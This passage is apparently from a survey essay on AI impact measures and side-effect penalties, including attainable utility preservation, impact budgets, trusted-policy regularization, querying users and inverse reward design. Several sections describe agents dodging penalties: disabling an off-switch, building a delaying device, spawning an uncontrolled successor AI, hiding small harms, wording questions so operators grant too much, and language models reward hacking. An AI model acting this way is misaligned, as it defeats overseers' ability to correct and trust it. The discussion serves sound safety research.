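Krakovna and Armstrong reached a similar view in the discussion of the bucket. She wrote that an impact measure doesn't have to be value-neutral as long as it needs less information about human preferences than learning values in general would, and he fully agreed. Armstrong reasoned that people with very different politics and morals can agree on what counts as low impact. Nearly all of them would tell a robot to avoid breaking the vases and ignore the air currents in the room.

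For a cancer cure, the list of exempt consequences might include patients noticing that they feel better, more people being alive, and those people using more resources. Most people could accept this list without agreeing on a theory of the good life. But the number of exemptions grows with the number of tasks. An AI meant to do any job would need lists that together covered a large part of what people want, which is closer to what Turner had in mind.

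Even a short list can depend on more values than it mentions. Arbital describes programmers who teach an AI that rocks and shoes are not people and that Alice and Bob are, but who don't think to include a brain frozen in the hope of later revival. By many natural measures, the brain is more like a rock than like Alice, so the AI will probably classify it as a non-person. People who want to avoid harming anyone would treat it as a person until they knew otherwise.

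"More people being alive" could fail in the same way. The designer is thinking of recovered patients going home, but an AI might satisfy the description by keeping patients permanently unconscious on machines. If the AI is choosing only among ordinary treatments, it can share very little of the designer's understanding of human values and still interpret the entry as the designer does. It needs to share more of that understanding as it becomes able to find plans the designer never imagined.

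## Penalties that exempt nothing

If intended effects are hard to describe, the designer could exempt none of them and change what is penalized. Penalizing all change blocks useful work, which requires change. The designer could instead penalize something that most tasks need little of, such as gaining power or losing future options. Attainable utility preservation does this by penalizing the agent for changes in its own abilities.

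### Charging for ability instead of change

The penalty is the average gap between how well the agent could pursue each auxiliary goal after acting and after doing nothing for one step. With n auxiliary goals, which can be random, the agent receives

û(s, a) − (μ/n) × sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

where Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent could achieve on goal i after taking action a in state s.

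Suppose a robot near a vase has three auxiliary goals. With invented numbers, its estimates might be:

| Action | Polish the vase | Reach the window | Stack the crates | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Step round the vase | 7.9 | 6.1 | 4 | 0.07 |
| Break the vase | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2.67 |
| Disable its off-switch | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

The robot uses these goals only to measure what it could do. Breaking the vase rules out one goal. Disabling the off-switch makes all three easier, because nobody can then interrupt the robot, so it receives an even larger penalty than breaking the vase.

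None of these numbers depends on û, so a mistake in û can't remove a penalty. The penalty for useful work stays low mainly when the agent could undo that work. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) shows that easily reversible actions incur only a light penalty. In his 2018 post, TurnTrout considers painting cars pink low impact, but filling the universe with pink cars is high impact because the agent could do little else afterwards.

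The vase-painting robot therefore receives the same penalty for red paint as for blue, and only a small one if the paint washes off. The penalty doesn't copy or correct the mistake about the colour, but it does give the robot a reason to keep repainting possible.

This helps less in the field of pests and bees. Random goals don't distinguish the two insects, so killing a bee should change the agent's abilities about as much as killing a pest. As with the penalty on all change, no value of μ then makes the agent kill the pests and spare the bees.

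TurnTrout also argued that useful actions always incur some penalty. If an action makes û easier to achieve than doing nothing would, it must also change how well the agent could achieve some other goal. A commenter found his proof unclear but sketched a simpler one. The argument applies when the auxiliary set contains every possible goal. If the set contains only a few, some actions may incur no penalty.

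### The SafeLife experiment

In 2020, Turner and colleagues tested the method in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent moves around a large grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. In three tasks it earned reward for keeping grey cells alive in marked places, and in a fourth for removing red cells. The grid also had green patterns, which did not affect û. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with the arrangement that would have existed without the agent.

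The researchers used a single auxiliary goal, which nobody chose by hand. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while they recorded its observations. A neural network then learned to compress these observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward, then 3.9 million steps learning the task while μ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

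On the easiest grey-cell task, the penalized agent caused 28% of the side effects of an agent trained without a penalty. On a version where yellow cells appeared at random, it caused 39%. It also earned more reward than the unpenalized agent on both tasks. But with more green cells in the grid, it caused 63% of the side effects and earned less reward, and on the red-cell task it caused about three quarters of the side effects.

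One simple penalty applied to every cell that differed from its starting value. On the red-cell task, it reduced side effects more than attainable utility preservation did, but the agent earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned nothing and wandered erratically.

A further experiment on the easiest task varied the final value of μ:

| Final μ | Reward | Side-effect score |
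|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

At a penalty weight of 0.1, the agent avoided almost half the side effects while giving up very little reward, but at 5 it stopped moving. Adding auxiliary goals didn't help, and with eight the reward fell to 0.2. This surprised the researchers because extra goals had reduced side effects in earlier, much smaller grids without harming the task.

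Halving the damage is impressive for a method that has no description of green cells. But û had the right target in all four tasks and left out only the green patterns, so this was another test of filling gaps in a correct objective. It doesn't show what the agent would do if û rewarded it for creating the wrong cells.

Overman and Bayati adapted the method for language-model agents in 2026. They treat the main reward as possibly misspecified, but the designer still has to supply the auxiliary rewards and choose a default action. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the original method protects the agent's own options, so an option that matters only to somebody else is unprotected unless losing it also changes what the agent can do.

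### An impact budget

The designer still has to decide how much change in ability to allow. TurnTrout proposed measuring it in paperclips. A device makes one whenever the agent sends it a signal, and the penalty for sending that signal becomes the unit of impact. The designer gives the agent a budget of N units, so it maximises

û − (total penalty) / (N × unit)

Since û lies between 0 and 1, a plan that uses more than N units can never score higher than doing nothing. To stop the agent from inflating the unit, the proposal adds a penalty of 1.01, which is more than the agent could gain from û, to any action the agent expects to increase the unit.

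The designer starts with a small N and raises it until the agent produces an acceptable plan. Raising N has the same effect as lowering μ, but N is easier to interpret. This approach, too, is safe only if acceptable plans incur far smaller penalties than catastrophic ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a medical research plan scores 0.5 on û and incurs a penalty of 1,000 units, while taking over the world scores 1 and incurs a penalty of a million. The research plan beats doing nothing once N exceeds 2,000, and the takeover beats the research plan only when N exceeds 1,998,000, so the designer has a wide range in which to stop.

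Now suppose the acceptable plan is to run a country's energy grid, which gives the agent so much control that the penalty is 500,000 units. If the plan scores 0.5, it becomes worthwhile only when N exceeds a million, which is also when the agent starts to prefer the takeover. No value of N therefore leads the agent to choose the acceptable plan. Penalizing ability separates tasks that change a lot from tasks that need a lot of power, which a penalty on all change can't do. But for a task that does need a lot of power, the original problem returns.

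The range also depends on û. If û gave the grid plan 0.9, the takeover would score only 0.1 higher, and N could go up to five million before the agent preferred the takeover. So the designer's room for error is smallest when û greatly overrates the catastrophic plan.

Some objections apply even to modest tasks. Shah doubted that the agent could do anything useful, since any unfamiliar action might make people slightly more likely to switch it off, which would change its abilities. Krakovna worried that penalizing gains in ability would make the agent settle for worse solutions than it needs to for safety. She also noted that the switch in the off-switch test might be a supervisor's signal, which the agent should leave alone, or an obstacle, which it should disable. The penalty discourages disabling the switch in either case, and the agent would need more information to tell the two cases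 apart.

One important advantage of the budget over an exemption taken from û is that the designer, not û, decides when a plan is acceptable. If the robot paints its first vase red, the designer can see this and keep the budget where it is. But TurnTrout conceded that nobody knows which new plans a larger budget will allow until someone tries it. He agreed with Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, that the scheme invites abuse by greedy people, and he saw no robust, value-neutral way to find the lowest workable budget automatically. The designer may also miss some harms. The penalty discourages the agent from changing the chance that people will shut it down, so TurnTrout expected the agent to cause small harms only when it was practically sure that nobody would find out.

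### Where the objective comes back in

The agent still chooses its plan by weighing û against the penalty, so û determines how it uses the impact the penalty allows. If û specifies the wrong target, the agent uses that impact for the wrong thing. TurnTrout accepted this when he wrote that a safe impact measure might leave us with unaligned agents that do "small (bad) things instead of big (bad) things".

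He gave û a second role, in a part of the proposal called intent verification. Readers had found several ways for an agent to avoid the penalty. In one, an agent that plans to seize control builds a device that watches it and delays it by one step whenever it departs from the plan. Doing nothing then leaves the agent no better or worse off than taking the next step, so each step towards control appears to have no impact.

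TurnTrout's remedy, intent verification, was to add the prohibitive penalty of 1.01 to any action that doesn't make the agent's own goal, û, more attainable than doing nothing would. Building the device doesn't help with û, so the check should block it. Despite its name, intent verification tests actions against û, not the designer's intent, so an agent rewarded for dead bees passes the check when it kills one.

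The check can also block careful behaviour. Closing the front door on the way to the shop would fail the check because it doesn't bring the agent any closer to the shop. The detour round the vase can fail too. Suppose going straight through the vase scores 10 and the detour scores 9, because it adds two steps that each lower the score by 0.5. After waiting for one step, the robot could still go through the vase and score 9.5, but after stepping aside it can score at most 9. Stepping aside therefore makes û less attainable than doing nothing does, so the check blocks it.

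TurnTrout acknowledged that the check might be too strict, but preferred this to a check that was too lax. For agents whose actions are large, such as "go to the store and buy food", he suggested following the best plan for û until it becomes too impactful. Read literally, this means the robot would head straight towards the vase and stop there. He also mentioned allowing plans that are nearly the best, which might permit the detour, but somebody would then have to decide how close to the best a plan must be.

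In a later review of his own post, TurnTrout described the central idea differently, as an agent that maximises û but is penalised for becoming more able to do so. This penalty uses û directly, but in the opposite way from an exemption, which removes the penalty from whatever û rewards and so relies on û being right. Here the agent is penalised for gaining power to pursue û whether û is right or wrong. This seems a promising way to use a faulty objective, but it restrains only gains in power, and the agent in the field may already have all the power it needs to kill the bees.

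### Power-seeking and ordinary side effects

In the discussion below Vika's 2020 post on baselines, Turner distinguished between using an impact measure to stop an AI from seeking catastrophic amounts of power and using it to avoid ordinary side effects, such as breaking vases or running over ten cats instead of two pigeons. He thought the first could probably be done without any knowledge of human categories, if a clean solution exists at all. He expected methods like his to achieve much of the second, but not all of it.

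He gave two reasons. How bad some effects are depends on what people value, and an agent's options don't reflect how much worse people think it is to kill a cat than a pigeon. Other effects are too far from the agent. If it breaks a vase on the other side of the planet, its ability to pursue its auxiliary goals may not change.

The discussion began with a self-driving car. Armstrong argued that a measure must include the information that a dead pedestrian is bad and a pigeon taking flight is fine. Krakovna replied that hitting the pedestrian removes more options than startling the pigeon, so a measure based on options already distinguishes them. Koen Holtman then asked about a choice between running over one person, several pigeons or several cats, and doubted that adjusting a few constants could capture what people think about that choice. Krakovna agreed that designers probably can't do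 entirely without such knowledge, though an agent might learn much of it by observing how people have arranged the world.

Turner gave priority to power-seeking because he considered side effects a lost cause if a superhuman agent is also seeking power. This priority makes sense for the worst outcomes, but it limits what a penalty without exemptions can offer. The penalty may prevent a paperclip AI from seizing the Earth, but it does much less to prevent an agent from pursuing a wrong target that needs no extra power, such as red paint or dead bees.

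Even the part about power has a gap. *Low impact agency* reports a result by Armstrong about measures that depend on the agent's own abilities. If such a measure discourages the agent from gaining ability, the agent can avoid the penalty by creating another AI that it doesn't control, since that AI's abilities don't count as its own, or perhaps by persuading a person to act for it. This doesn't work against a measure that discourages losing ability, because creating a second AI doesn't restore what the first has lost. Armstrong's result conflicts with Turner's 2018 claim that creating a powerful successor would count as having about the same impact as being one. It also affects the purpose for which Turner thought his approach needed least human input.

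### If the true objective arrives later

The case for preserving options rests on the designer correcting û in time. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, made this exact. Their agent doesn't know the true objective, but it has a probability for each possible one. At every step there is a chance p that a person reveals the true objective, which the agent then follows. Until that happens, its best policy is to maximise

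expected true reward − p/(1 − p) × (V after inaction − V now)

where V is the most the agent could achieve from a given state once it knew the objective, averaged over all the objectives it considers possible.

This has the form û − μR, with μ equal to p/(1 − p). If the chance of correction is 10% per step, μ is about 0.11, and if the chance is 1%, μ is about 0.01. So the agent should care more about keeping its options open when it expects correction soon. (The paper states the opposite limit, that μ grows without bound as p approaches zero, but this doesn't follow from its formula.)

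For example, suppose the vase-painting robot uses permanent paint, and a painted vase is worth 1 at every later step if it is the right colour and 0 if it is the wrong one. The robot values each step at 99% of the one before. If the chance of correction is 10% per step, it should wait unless it is at least 91% sure that the designer wants red. If the chance is 1%, waiting is worth so little that the robot should immediately paint the vase the more likely of the two colours. If the paint washes off, the robot has no reason to wait in either case.

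This model needs no exemption, because it penalizes an effect only to the extent that it might spoil a possible objective. But û remains, in the form of the list of possible objectives and their probabilities. If the designer is certain of red, the robot has no reason to wait. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this uncertainty is also hard to specify.

The model also differs from attainable utility preservation in that it has no absolute value, so the agent benefits from gaining ability. That is reasonable in Turner and colleagues' model, because the person's correction arrives whatever the agent does. But a real agent might gain ability by preventing people from correcting it, a danger they mention.

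They tested attainable utility preservation against this standard in two of the small grids from *Conservative Agency*, one with a crate and one with a person. The agent followed û for ten steps and was then free to pursue the true objective. Across 1,000 random true objectives, the penalized agent did better than an unpenalized one 780 times in the crate grid but only 493 times in the person grid, which is no better than chance.

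They also tried the exact opposite of the intended objective, which punished reaching the goal and rewarded the side effect. The penalized agent scored slightly lower than the unpenalized one, by 2 points in the crate grid and 20 in the other. With the intended objective, it scored 472 and 495 points higher. This comes closer than SafeLife to testing a wrong target. It shows that the agent can still change course under the penalty, but not that the penalty limits the harm done before the correction.

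### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer who already has a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that behaves acceptably can use that policy, rather than inaction, as the default and penalize the agent for departing from it. The agent is then not penalized for doing what the trusted policy would do, even if this changes the world a great deal.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, worked out when this protects against a wrong û. They assume that û and the true reward are correlated, with coefficient r, in the situations the trusted policy encounters. A traffic designer might reward average speed, for example, because among ordinary drivers higher speeds go with shorter journeys. An agent that maximised average speed blocked the motorway slip roads, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while other cars waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever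 block slip roads, so the correlation was no evidence that higher average speed would still go with shorter journeys when an agent did.

Their agent maximises

û − μ√D, with μ = σ√(1 − r²)

where σ is how much û varies under the trusted policy. D measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over situations and actions. If the trusted policy spends 1% of its time in some situation and the agent spends 2%, √D is about 0.1. If the agent spends half its time there, √D is about 4.9. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the agent's true reward, and as long as that bound is above the trusted policy's reward, the agent can't do worse than the trusted policy. The proof doesn't cover situations that the trusted policy never visits.

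They tested five environments with flawed rewards. Besides the traffic example, a pandemic simulator left out the political cost of lockdowns, an insulin controller put the cost of insulin before the patient's health, a chatbot learned from a weak model of human preferences, and a gardening robot could stand in a sprinkler that made every tomato look watered. The table shows the true reward, taking the median of five runs:

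| Environment | Trusted policy | û with no penalty | û with penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

This is better evidence about limiting damage than the SafeLife experiment, because here û rewards some of the wrong things. The penalty prevented the collapse in all five cases. However, the researchers chose the best μ using the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have.

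A penalty commonly used to train language models compares only the probabilities of individual actions. With this penalty, the insulin controller did no better than the trusted policy, because small reductions in each dose add up to large changes in glucose levels.

The pandemic row shows how much performance can suffer when a penalty exempts nothing. The penalized agent achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the trusted policy in the traffic and insulin environments, but only 11% in the pandemic environment. Good pandemic policies probably differ a lot from the trusted one, in which case the penalty applies to the improvement as well as to the exploit.

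Experiments on language models in 2026 found a similar trade-off. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) restricts training to a few directions of change taken from a clean training run. Without the restriction, the model exploited the flawed reward within about 50 steps. With five or ten permitted directions, this took about 200 steps, and with one it had not happened after 400. But five or ten directions preserved more of the true reward, because a single direction left the model less able to adapt. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise notes that the usual penalty for leaving the initial policy also limits how much a model can learn. The trusted policy may also have faults. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) assumes that neither it nor the reward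 is perfect, and uses samples of the true reward to decide how to combine them.

The closest thing to an exemption in this work comes from Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They keep the assumption about correlation but maximise the lowest true reward that is consistent with it:

r × E − √(1 − r²) × √(D − E²)

E is the agent's average û, rescaled so that û has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the trusted policy. Subtracting E² exempts from the penalty the part of the agent's departure from that policy that shows up as higher û, so the exemption comes directly from the specified objective. But the formula also multiplies E by r, so the agent gets less credit for û when û is less reliable.

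Suppose r is 0.6, E is 3 and D is 25. The agent scores 3 − 0.8 × 5 = −1 under the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, and 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.4 under the new formula. The exemption lowers the penalty from 4 to 3.2, but the discount on û lowers the agent's score by 1.2, so the agent has less reason to depart from the trusted policy than under the first method. An exemption taken from û can therefore be safe if the designer also reduces the weight on û by the right amount. That requires knowing r, and Liu and colleagues say there is currently no principled way to choose its best value.

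In the same five environments, Liu and colleagues' agents had higher worst-case rewards than those of Laidlaw and colleagues and remained competitive on the true reward. But this doesn't show that the exemption helped, because Liu and colleagues also changed the strength of the penalty relative to û and spent longer training the network that estimates D. The longer training by itself improved the older method. Testing the exemption separately would require adding or removing only the E² term while holding everything else fixed, once with a û that has the right target and once with a û that has the wrong one.

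## Taking the exemption from a second source

The exemption that saved the bees could not have come from û, but a beekeeper could have supplied it in one sentence. A second source can lower c, the share of errors in û that the exemption copies. It rarely lowers c to zero, because it usually has something in common with û.

### Asking which changes are allowed

The simplest second source is a person who answers questions. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) works out how a robot should choose what to ask. The robot describes the world as a list of features, such as its own location, the state of each door and the cleanliness of the carpet. It may change "free" features and must leave "locked" ones alone. It treats all other features as locked until the user says otherwise.

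In their example, the robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet, which the robot would dirty. On each of two slower routes, it would have to move a box, which might contain something fragile, and open a door. On a fourth route, it would go round the boxes and only have to open the door.

Asking about every feature in a building would exhaust the user's patience, so the algorithm first finds the features that could matter:

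1. It plans the best route as if every unknown feature were free. This route crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
2. It locks the carpet and plans again. The new route moves the first box and opens the door, so these are relevant too.
3. It continues to lock combinations of relevant features and replan until no new features turn up.

This leaves four relevant features: the carpet, two boxes and the door. The building also has a third box and another door, but no answer from the user would make the robot change them, so it doesn't ask. The four features have 16 combinations, and the algorithm can skip 11 of them because it has already found the best route for each.

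If the robot may ask about only a few features, it picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the most it could lose by not having asked a different question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the carpet route is worth 10, the two box routes 8 and 7, the door route 6, and a long detour that the user already permits 3. If the robot asks only about the door, it could lose up to 7, because the carpet may have been free. If it asks only about the carpet, it could lose up to 3, because the carpet may be locked and the door free. So it asks about the carpet. With two questions, it asks about the carpet and the door, and can lose at most 2.

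In a simulated navigation task, the algorithm found queries faster than a more exhaustive search and found better queries than the best known heuristic.

The 2018 method assumes that the robot already has some permitted route. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, dropped this assumption and tried to find a safe route, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. In one example, both available routes change feature 1, while one also changes feature 2 and the other feature 3. The chance that the user permits the change is 50% for feature 1 and 60% for each of the others. Asking about feature 1 first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both routes at once. Starting with feature 2 or 3, which the user is more likely to permit, takes 2.24. If no safe route exists, the robot stops and tells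 the user.

In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) object that such methods don't suit cases where people want a robot to finish the job rather than stop, while doing as little unavoidable harm as it can.

As for independence, a mistake in û can lead the robot to ask about an unknown feature but can't unlock it. If the field agent's list separated pests from bees, and bees started out as unknown, the agent would have to ask whether it may kill bees, and the user would presumably refuse. This is a clear improvement on an exemption copied from û.

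But û also determines what the robot treats as settled before it asks any questions. The robot in the 2018 example assumes the switch is free without asking, because the user's goal implies it. A user who names the wrong switch therefore gets no chance to correct the mistake. Similarly, a designer who rewards dead insects may have implied that bees are free.

Permission is also coarse, because the algorithm treats each feature as either free or locked. If the user says that the colour of the vases may change, the robot can paint them red. Zhang and colleagues mention finer permissions, such as moving a box only a short distance or leaving interior doors open while exterior ones stay closed, but omit them for simplicity.

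The two sources may also share the list. The 2020 paper assumes that the robot already has the list and that the person understands it. If the field's designer relied on the same insect traps for both û and the list, the list might contain only "number of insects". The agent then cannot ask about bees, so it never learns what the beekeeper knows about them.

### Showing operators the largest effects

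Yudkowsky suggested a different use of people's judgement in case no neutral test can separate wanted consequences from unwanted ones. For each task, the operators would permit a few named consequences, and the agent would minimize everything else. Operators could also use the impact measure to sort a plan's predicted effects by size and review the largest before the agent acts. The measure would have to catch every large effect, but it wouldn't have to distinguish good effects from bad.

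This could catch a wrong target, but only if the ranking includes the effects that the penalty exempts. A full list for Plan B would show 90 dead bees next to 90 dead pests. If the software first removed the effects that û rewards, the bees would be missing from both the list and the penalty.

The operators' time is limited, too. In the discussion attached to *Low impact*, Yudkowsky imagined a team of ten checkers who can each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, or 440 checks between them. If the catastrophic effect is the thousandth item on the list, they will miss it. An effect's size is also an unreliable guide to its harm, as the chemical plant's toxic waste showed.

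Yudkowsky also warned that an agent might try to influence what its programmers permit, or look for consequences that they are likely to permit by mistake. In the field example, with only pests exempt and μ at 1, the agent's best plan scores 45. If the operators also permit the death of bees, its best plan scores 90. An agent that can choose its words can gain those 45 points by asking whether it may "reduce the insects", a phrase that covers bees as well as pests. This incentive comes from û, so the pressure on reviewers is strongest where û most overrates a harmful effect, which is also where their review is most needed.

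Zhang and colleagues' robot has no such incentive, because its algorithm treats the user's answers as fixed facts to discover. The incentive would be harder to rule out in an agent that can predict how people will respond to different questions.

### Learning the penalty from feedback

A person can't answer a question about everything, so an agent might instead generalize from limited examples. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this with a robot that pushes a box across a room and dirties the rug. In their approach, nothing counts as a side effect until feedback identifies it as one, which is the opposite of locking unknown features by default. The moved box never enters the penalty, so nobody has to exempt it.

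The agent first collects feedback. It then trains a model to predict the penalty for actions that the feedback didn't cover, and finally plans again with the predicted penalty included. The feedback can take several forms:

| Feedback | What the agent learns from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | The size of the penalty for randomly chosen actions | People may give the wrong numbers |
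| Approval | A yes or no for randomly chosen actions | People find isolated actions hard to judge |
| Correction | A person who stops the agent and names a better action | It requires constant supervision |
| Demonstration | Differences between its own plan and a person's | It covers only situations that the person visited |
| Exploration | Penalties the agent incurs in a simulator | The designer has to specify those penalties |

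The method also replaces the penalty scale μ with a fixed limit, called the slack, on how far û may fall short of the best value the agent can achieve. The agent first finds that best value, then reduces side effects as far as it can within the limit. For the box-moving robot, which loses 1 point by going round the vase, a slack of 1 is enough. An algorithm calculates the slack by comparing the best û with and without the harmful actions.

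The experiments used two simulated settings, each with five layouts on a 15-by-15 grid. In one, a robot pushed a box over surfaces it could dirty. In the other, a car could splash pedestrians by driving fast through puddles. A severe side effect carried a penalty of 10 and a mild one 5. With 500 samples, exact penalties and strict approval (in which the person rejects every harmful action) greatly reduced side effects. Correction also worked with few samples. Even with more demonstrations, the agent didn't always minimize side effects, but it still did better than with no feedback.

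These results depended on what the agent could perceive. When the researchers removed the surface type from the robot's description of the world, the robot could no longer connect the feedback with the rug, and it learned less well. This is a likely way for an objective and a learned penalty to share a blind spot, because a designer who doesn't think of rugs will leave them out of û and probably also out of the features from which the agent learns.

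Saisubramanian and colleagues have another method that avoids this problem. A person looks at sample runs of the agent and rearranges the room, for instance by removing the rug. The agent doesn't need to know what a rug is, because the person uses their own understanding of the room.

The slack creates a further difficulty if û has the wrong target. Suppose feedback has correctly taught the field agent that killing bees is harmful. Its best plan by û is Plan C, which scores 95, and the plan that spares the bees scores 45. In the experiments, the slack needed to avoid side effects was typically within 15% of the cost of the task. With a slack of 15%, the field agent needs a û of at least 81, so it chooses Plan B and kills 90 bees that it knows it should spare. The slack would have to be 50 points to save them. Here the second source is independent and correct, but it can't protect the bees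 because û takes priority. (Saisubramanian and colleagues designed the method for side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, and they assume that the agent's model of its task is reliable.)

Amodei and colleagues had proposed taking the feedback from other tasks. An agent would learn a general penalty from many tasks, using separate parameters for side effects and for the task itself. They reasoned that side effects may be more alike across tasks than goals are. A painting robot, a cleaning robot and a factory robot have different jobs, but none of them should knock over the furniture. They added that a penalty known to be safe on one task might be easier to show safe on another.

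A penalty learned from cleaning can't copy a mistake in the painting robot's objective, but it can't supply the painting robot's exemption either. Cleaning robots and factory robots would both learn to leave the colour of the walls alone, but the painting robot needs permission to change it. Intended effects differ from task to task, so a transferred penalty still needs an exemption from someone who knows the particular task. If the same team builds every robot, the penalty may also contain gaps that the team repeats in each objective.

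### Predicting what people would object to

Researchers disagree about how well an agent could learn from human oversight to avoid side effects. Krakovna and colleagues thought this was unclear, while the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was much more optimistic in the discussion of *Low impact*. He proposed that an agent should avoid changes that it predicts a person would call problematic if asked. An agent that predicts badly would think that many changes might be problematic, and could respond to this uncertainty by being careful.

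Christiano argued that this should work at least as well as a hand-written impact measure. Suppose an agent can't learn which changes are important but can learn which are big, and 1% of big changes are important. It can then predict a 1% chance of importance for every big change, and a reasonable learner will do at least as well as that. So an agent that can learn what a big change is gets the benefit of an impact measure without anyone defining one.

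The argument is sound as a comparison, but it sets a low standard. A plan with 10,000 big changes would contain about 100 important ones, and the agent couldn't identify them, so Yudkowsky's team of ten would need more than three weeks to check all 10,000. He expected that any procedure strict enough to catch the disasters would also flag a huge number of harmless changes. But a hand-written measure of size would have the same problem, so this is no reason to prefer one.

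Yudkowsky's stronger objection is that someone who trains a predictor on labelled examples may not know what rule it has learned. The rule could work until the agent gains new options and then fail, much as the right pattern of static can fool an image classifier. The planner makes this more likely, because it searches for plans that the predictor will accept. If people understood what low impact consists of, they could be more confident about how the agent would treat new options. Christiano was thinking of a similar danger, in which a weak agent proposes simple plans but a smarter successor's plans may be partly optimized to look low-impact.

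In another exchange on Arbital, Christiano applied the idea to the task itself, treating the instruction "paint all the cars pink" as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. He thought the question of which problems an agent can learn to handle was empirical, and pointed out that learning has a better record than writing rules by hand. Yudkowsky replied that the crucial evidence might not arrive in time. A simple system might learn the concept perfectly only because the test problems resemble the training problems, and if it failed, defenders of the approach could say that a more powerful system would succeed. He didn't object to trying both approaches in parallel.

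Christiano's proposal helps with an exemption because it treats û as only one piece of evidence among many. An agent that can predict the designer's reaction to red vases doesn't have to paint them red just because û rewards it. Dead bees are also a familiar kind of harm, so a predictor probably wouldn't need to generalize much to recognize the harm.

But a prediction of what people would say reflects their false beliefs. If the designer thinks the traps catch only pests, they will not object to a plan that removes everything the traps count from the field. Asking someone else would help, unless that person relies on the same trap counts. Even if different people supply the objective and the objections, both groups will mostly have considered ordinary plans, so both could be wrong about a very unusual one. The usual advice to use independent data doesn't prevent this.

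### Inferring preferences from the surroundings

Some evidence about people's preferences exists before anyone writes an objective or answers a question. Shah and colleagues' 2019 method draws this evidence from the state the agent finds the world in. Krakovna and colleagues describe the method as assuming that people have already organized this state to suit their preferences. Saisubramanian and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid penalizing good side effects along with bad ones.

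An example with invented numbers shows how this kind of inference could work. A vase has stood for 60 days in a room that people often cross. If they didn't care about it, they would have a 5% chance of breaking it each day, and its chance of lasting 60 days would be about 5%. If they did care, the daily chance of breaking it would be 0.1%, and its chance of lasting 60 days would be about 94%. An agent that thought both possibilities equally likely beforehand should now be about 95% sure that people care about the vase.

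This method does not rely on the designer's memory, so it is well suited to side conditions the designer forgot. Its evidence is what everyone who used the room did over two months, including people who never spoke to the designer.

The present state is less useful for finding the intended effects, since these are departures from it. The field contains as many pests as bees, and an agent can't tell from the numbers alone which of them people want, though it might be able to from other traces. A row of well-kept hives suggests that somebody values the bees. Traps suggest that somebody wants fewer insects, but these are the same traps that misled the designer, so an agent that relied on them could repeat the mistake.

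The agent also needs to know what people were able to change. Patients have cancer because nobody can cure it, not because anyone prefers them to have it. An agent that overlooked this would conclude that people don't mind cancer, and would treat the cure as a side effect to avoid.

### Treating the objective as evidence

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the agent should doubt û itself. In their method, inverse reward design, the written objective is evidence about the intended one. By Bayes' rule,

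P(u* | û) ∝ P(û | u*) × P(u*)

where P(û | u*) is the chance that a designer who wanted u* would have written û. The method takes this chance to be high if pursuing û gives good results, by the standard of u*, in the environment that the designer had in mind. So û is informative about that environment and much less informative about others.

Suppose the designer wrote "percentage of insects removed" for a greenhouse that contains pests and no bees. In the greenhouse, this objective works equally well whether the designer wanted to remove all insects or only pests, so it provides no evidence about bees. When somebody moves the agent to the field, it should still consider both possibilities:

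| Plan | If all insects should go | If bees should stay |
|---|---|---|
| A: 90 pests | 45 | 90 |
| B: 90 pests, 90 bees | 90 | 0 |

These values are invented, and the last column subtracts a point for every dead bee. A cautious agent that compares the worst outcomes chooses Plan A, because Plan A is worth at least 45 and Plan B might be worth nothing. An agent that compares averages chooses Plan A if it thinks the chance that the bees should stay is above one in three. Either agent can therefore spare the bees even if its objective is faulty, without an impact penalty or an exemption.

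The evidence for the method comes from small cases. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of simple test environments, mentions promising results in avoiding side effects on toy problems. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that the method's inventors acknowledged it doesn't scale to large, complex settings. They add that changing the reward of a system already in use requires extensive testing, in case the change introduces new risks.

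The protection also disappears if the designer wrote û for this field, with the bees in it, and chose the wrong measure because of the traps. An agent that assumes û works well in the environment the designer wrote it for will then conclude that the designer doesn't mind losing the bees. So inverse reward design helps when an objective is used in a situation its designer never considered, but it can make the agent more confident in a mistake about a situation the designer did consider.

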